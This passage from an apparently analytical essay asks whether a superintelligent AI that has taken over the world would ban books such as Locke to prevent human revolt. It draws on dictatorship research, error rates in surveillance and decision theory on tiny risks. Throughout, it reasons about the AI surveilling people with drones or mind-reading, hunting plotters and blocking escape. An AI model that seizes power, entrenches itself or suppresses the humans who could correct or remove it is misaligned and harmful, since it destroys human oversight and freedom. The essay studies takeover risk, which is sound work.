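Repression can also leave a ruler less well informed. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) observes that dictators can't tell whether their subjects worship them sincerely or only because they have to. The emperor Nero was proud of his lyre playing, and when Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize, he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less he learns about what they think, so a powerful ruler has more reason to feel insecure.

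*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines this claim with a model. People in the model always cheer a popular ruler, and they are more likely to cheer an unpopular one when the regime is more repressive. Suppose a ruler starts with an even chance of being popular. If an unpopular ruler would be cheered 20% of the time, hearing cheers raises the chance that he is popular to 83%. If an unpopular ruler would be cheered 90% of the time, hearing cheers raises the chance to only 53%, so he learns very little from them.

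But a repressive state can also call out its security forces more easily. In the model, very repressive rulers always call them out, whether or not anyone is plotting. Rulers of moderately repressive states may instead trust that the public's cheers are sincere, and sometimes they are wrong. In 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest. The crowd jeered him, and he was overthrown and executed within four days.

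A custodian with drones permanently on guard would be like the very repressive ruler, and would not need to know whether people liked it. It would still need to find plots, and a ban might make that harder. Suppose suppression halved the number of people looking for means but made each of them twice as likely to succeed, because they no longer revealed themselves by borrowing Locke from the library or talking about him where a drone could hear. The AI would then have spent resources enforcing the ban and lost the culture without reducing the risk.

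### Whether better information solves both problems

Hidden opinions are a problem for today's AI systems too. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people who fear repression hide what they think, which leaves less useful data for training an AI to control them. The abstract of an earlier version, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censored Chinese material less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression.

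Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, adds that Chinese internet users keep inventing puns and coded phrases, so platforms still need human censors for ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, finds hope in this, but a superintelligence would presumably understand the puns. It would also have a vast amount of writing from before the takeover, when people had no reason to hide their thoughts from it, though that writing would become a poorer guide as language and customs changed.

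The AI would need extremely accurate information to avoid punishing the innocent. Suppose 8,000 of eight billion people would become dangerous if they read Locke, and the AI could classify each person with 99.9% accuracy. It would correctly flag nearly all of the 8,000 as dangerous, but it would also flag about eight million harmless people. To flag no more harmless people than dangerous ones, it could misclassify at most about one harmless person in a million.

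A superintelligence might be able to identify the few people it considered a threat, and then it could watch them and let almost everyone else read Locke. Better information would therefore weaken the case for a general ban, because a ban would prevent few additional revolts. Better information would not necessarily make the AI gentler with the people it identified. In the model of Stalin's terror, it reduces the number of victims once a dictator has chosen repression, but it also makes him more likely to choose repression over elections. Xu likewise found more arrests where surveillance was better.

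Frightened people could hide much less of what they think from a custodian that could observe them everywhere, and nothing from one that could read their minds. But it would still learn only what they thought at the time. A child who will become rebellious after reading Locke in ten years has no rebellious thoughts to detect now. The AI could also know exactly who wanted to escape without knowing whether it had overlooked a way out.

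### Risks too small to act on

The AI might also ignore very small risks, as people often do. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines the view that we should leave tiny probabilities out of practical decisions. The simplest version is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, mentions three proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. His contemporary Condorcet suggested one in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton more recently suggested one in two quadrillion.

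An AI with Buffon's threshold would ignore a yearly risk of 10^-12, but not the 0.5% it adds up to over five billion years. Even Monton's far lower threshold doesn't avoid this problem, because a yearly risk of 10^-12 is only about 10^-16 an hour, which is below that threshold too. Kosonen thinks it would be mad to ignore a large total risk just because one had divided it into small enough pieces. Similarly, an AI that considered the library one book at a time might find each book too harmless to ban, even if all of them together posed a risk it would act on.

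Bounded preferences could make an AI very concerned about tiny risks, even though losing everything would count as only a limited loss. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, call a theory timid if it recommends passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A custodian that already had nearly everything it wanted could be timid in this sense. Extra galaxies would hardly matter to it, so it would give up a great many of them to make what it had slightly safer, and what it lost through a ban would seem trivial.

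The AI would also have to consider that its own figures might be wrong. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that its calculations were wrong and that the true risk of revolt was 1%. That possibility alone would contribute 10^-8, ten times the one-in-a-billion risk it had calculated. This would not by itself justify banning the books as a precaution, because the AI could be just as wrong about the ban. A one-in-a-million chance that the ban would raise the risk of revolt by one percentage point also contributes 10^-8.
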